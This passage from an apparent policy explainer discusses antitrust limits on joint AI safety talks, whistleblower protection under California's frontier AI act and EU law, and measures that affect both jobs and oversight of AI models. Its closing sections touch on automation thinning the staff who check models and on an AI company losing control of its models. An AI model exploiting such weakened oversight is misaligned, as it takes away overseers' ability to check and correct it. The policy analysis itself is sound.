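Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

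### Who may report a danger?

Whistleblower laws protect some of the people that verification depends on. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities or through internal channels. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

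The act covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It may therefore leave out an engineer in another department who sees a falsified test, or a contractor who trains the model. It also does not clearly protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside researcher. This gap matters because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over such contacts. European whistleblower law is broader in that it covers contractors, and it applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act.

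Neither law can protect someone from losing their job to automation. If AI can do a whistleblower's work, it can be hard to prove that a layoff was retaliation. Employees who expect to be replaced soon may have less to lose by speaking up, but they may also depend more on a good reference.

### Can one rule protect both workers and control?

Some measures reduce one risk but worsen the other. A requirement to use 70% of chips for customers would slow AI research, but could make AI cheaper for employers who want to replace their staff. A completion payment compensates workers for lost jobs, but at an AI company it would reward them for finishing the handover sooner. A ruling like Zhou's could keep experienced people at an AI company, but would not ensure that they checked anything.

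Consulting workers early could help protect oversight as well as jobs. Before an AI company automated a testing team, for example, the team's representatives could ask who would check the results afterwards. Because they would have an interest in exaggerating the danger, someone independent would need to assess their concerns. Chan and colleagues' headcount indicator could help if it were broken down by team and seniority, since it would then show both where jobs were disappearing and where fewer people were left to check the models.

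Comprehension audits would connect the two aims more directly. A company could not release work that none of its staff understood, so it would have a reason to keep experts and train their successors. But this would protect only a small number of jobs, and not those of call centre workers replaced by the resulting model. Most displaced workers would still have to rely on ordinary labour law for protection, and an AI company could meet all its duties to them and still lose control of its models.
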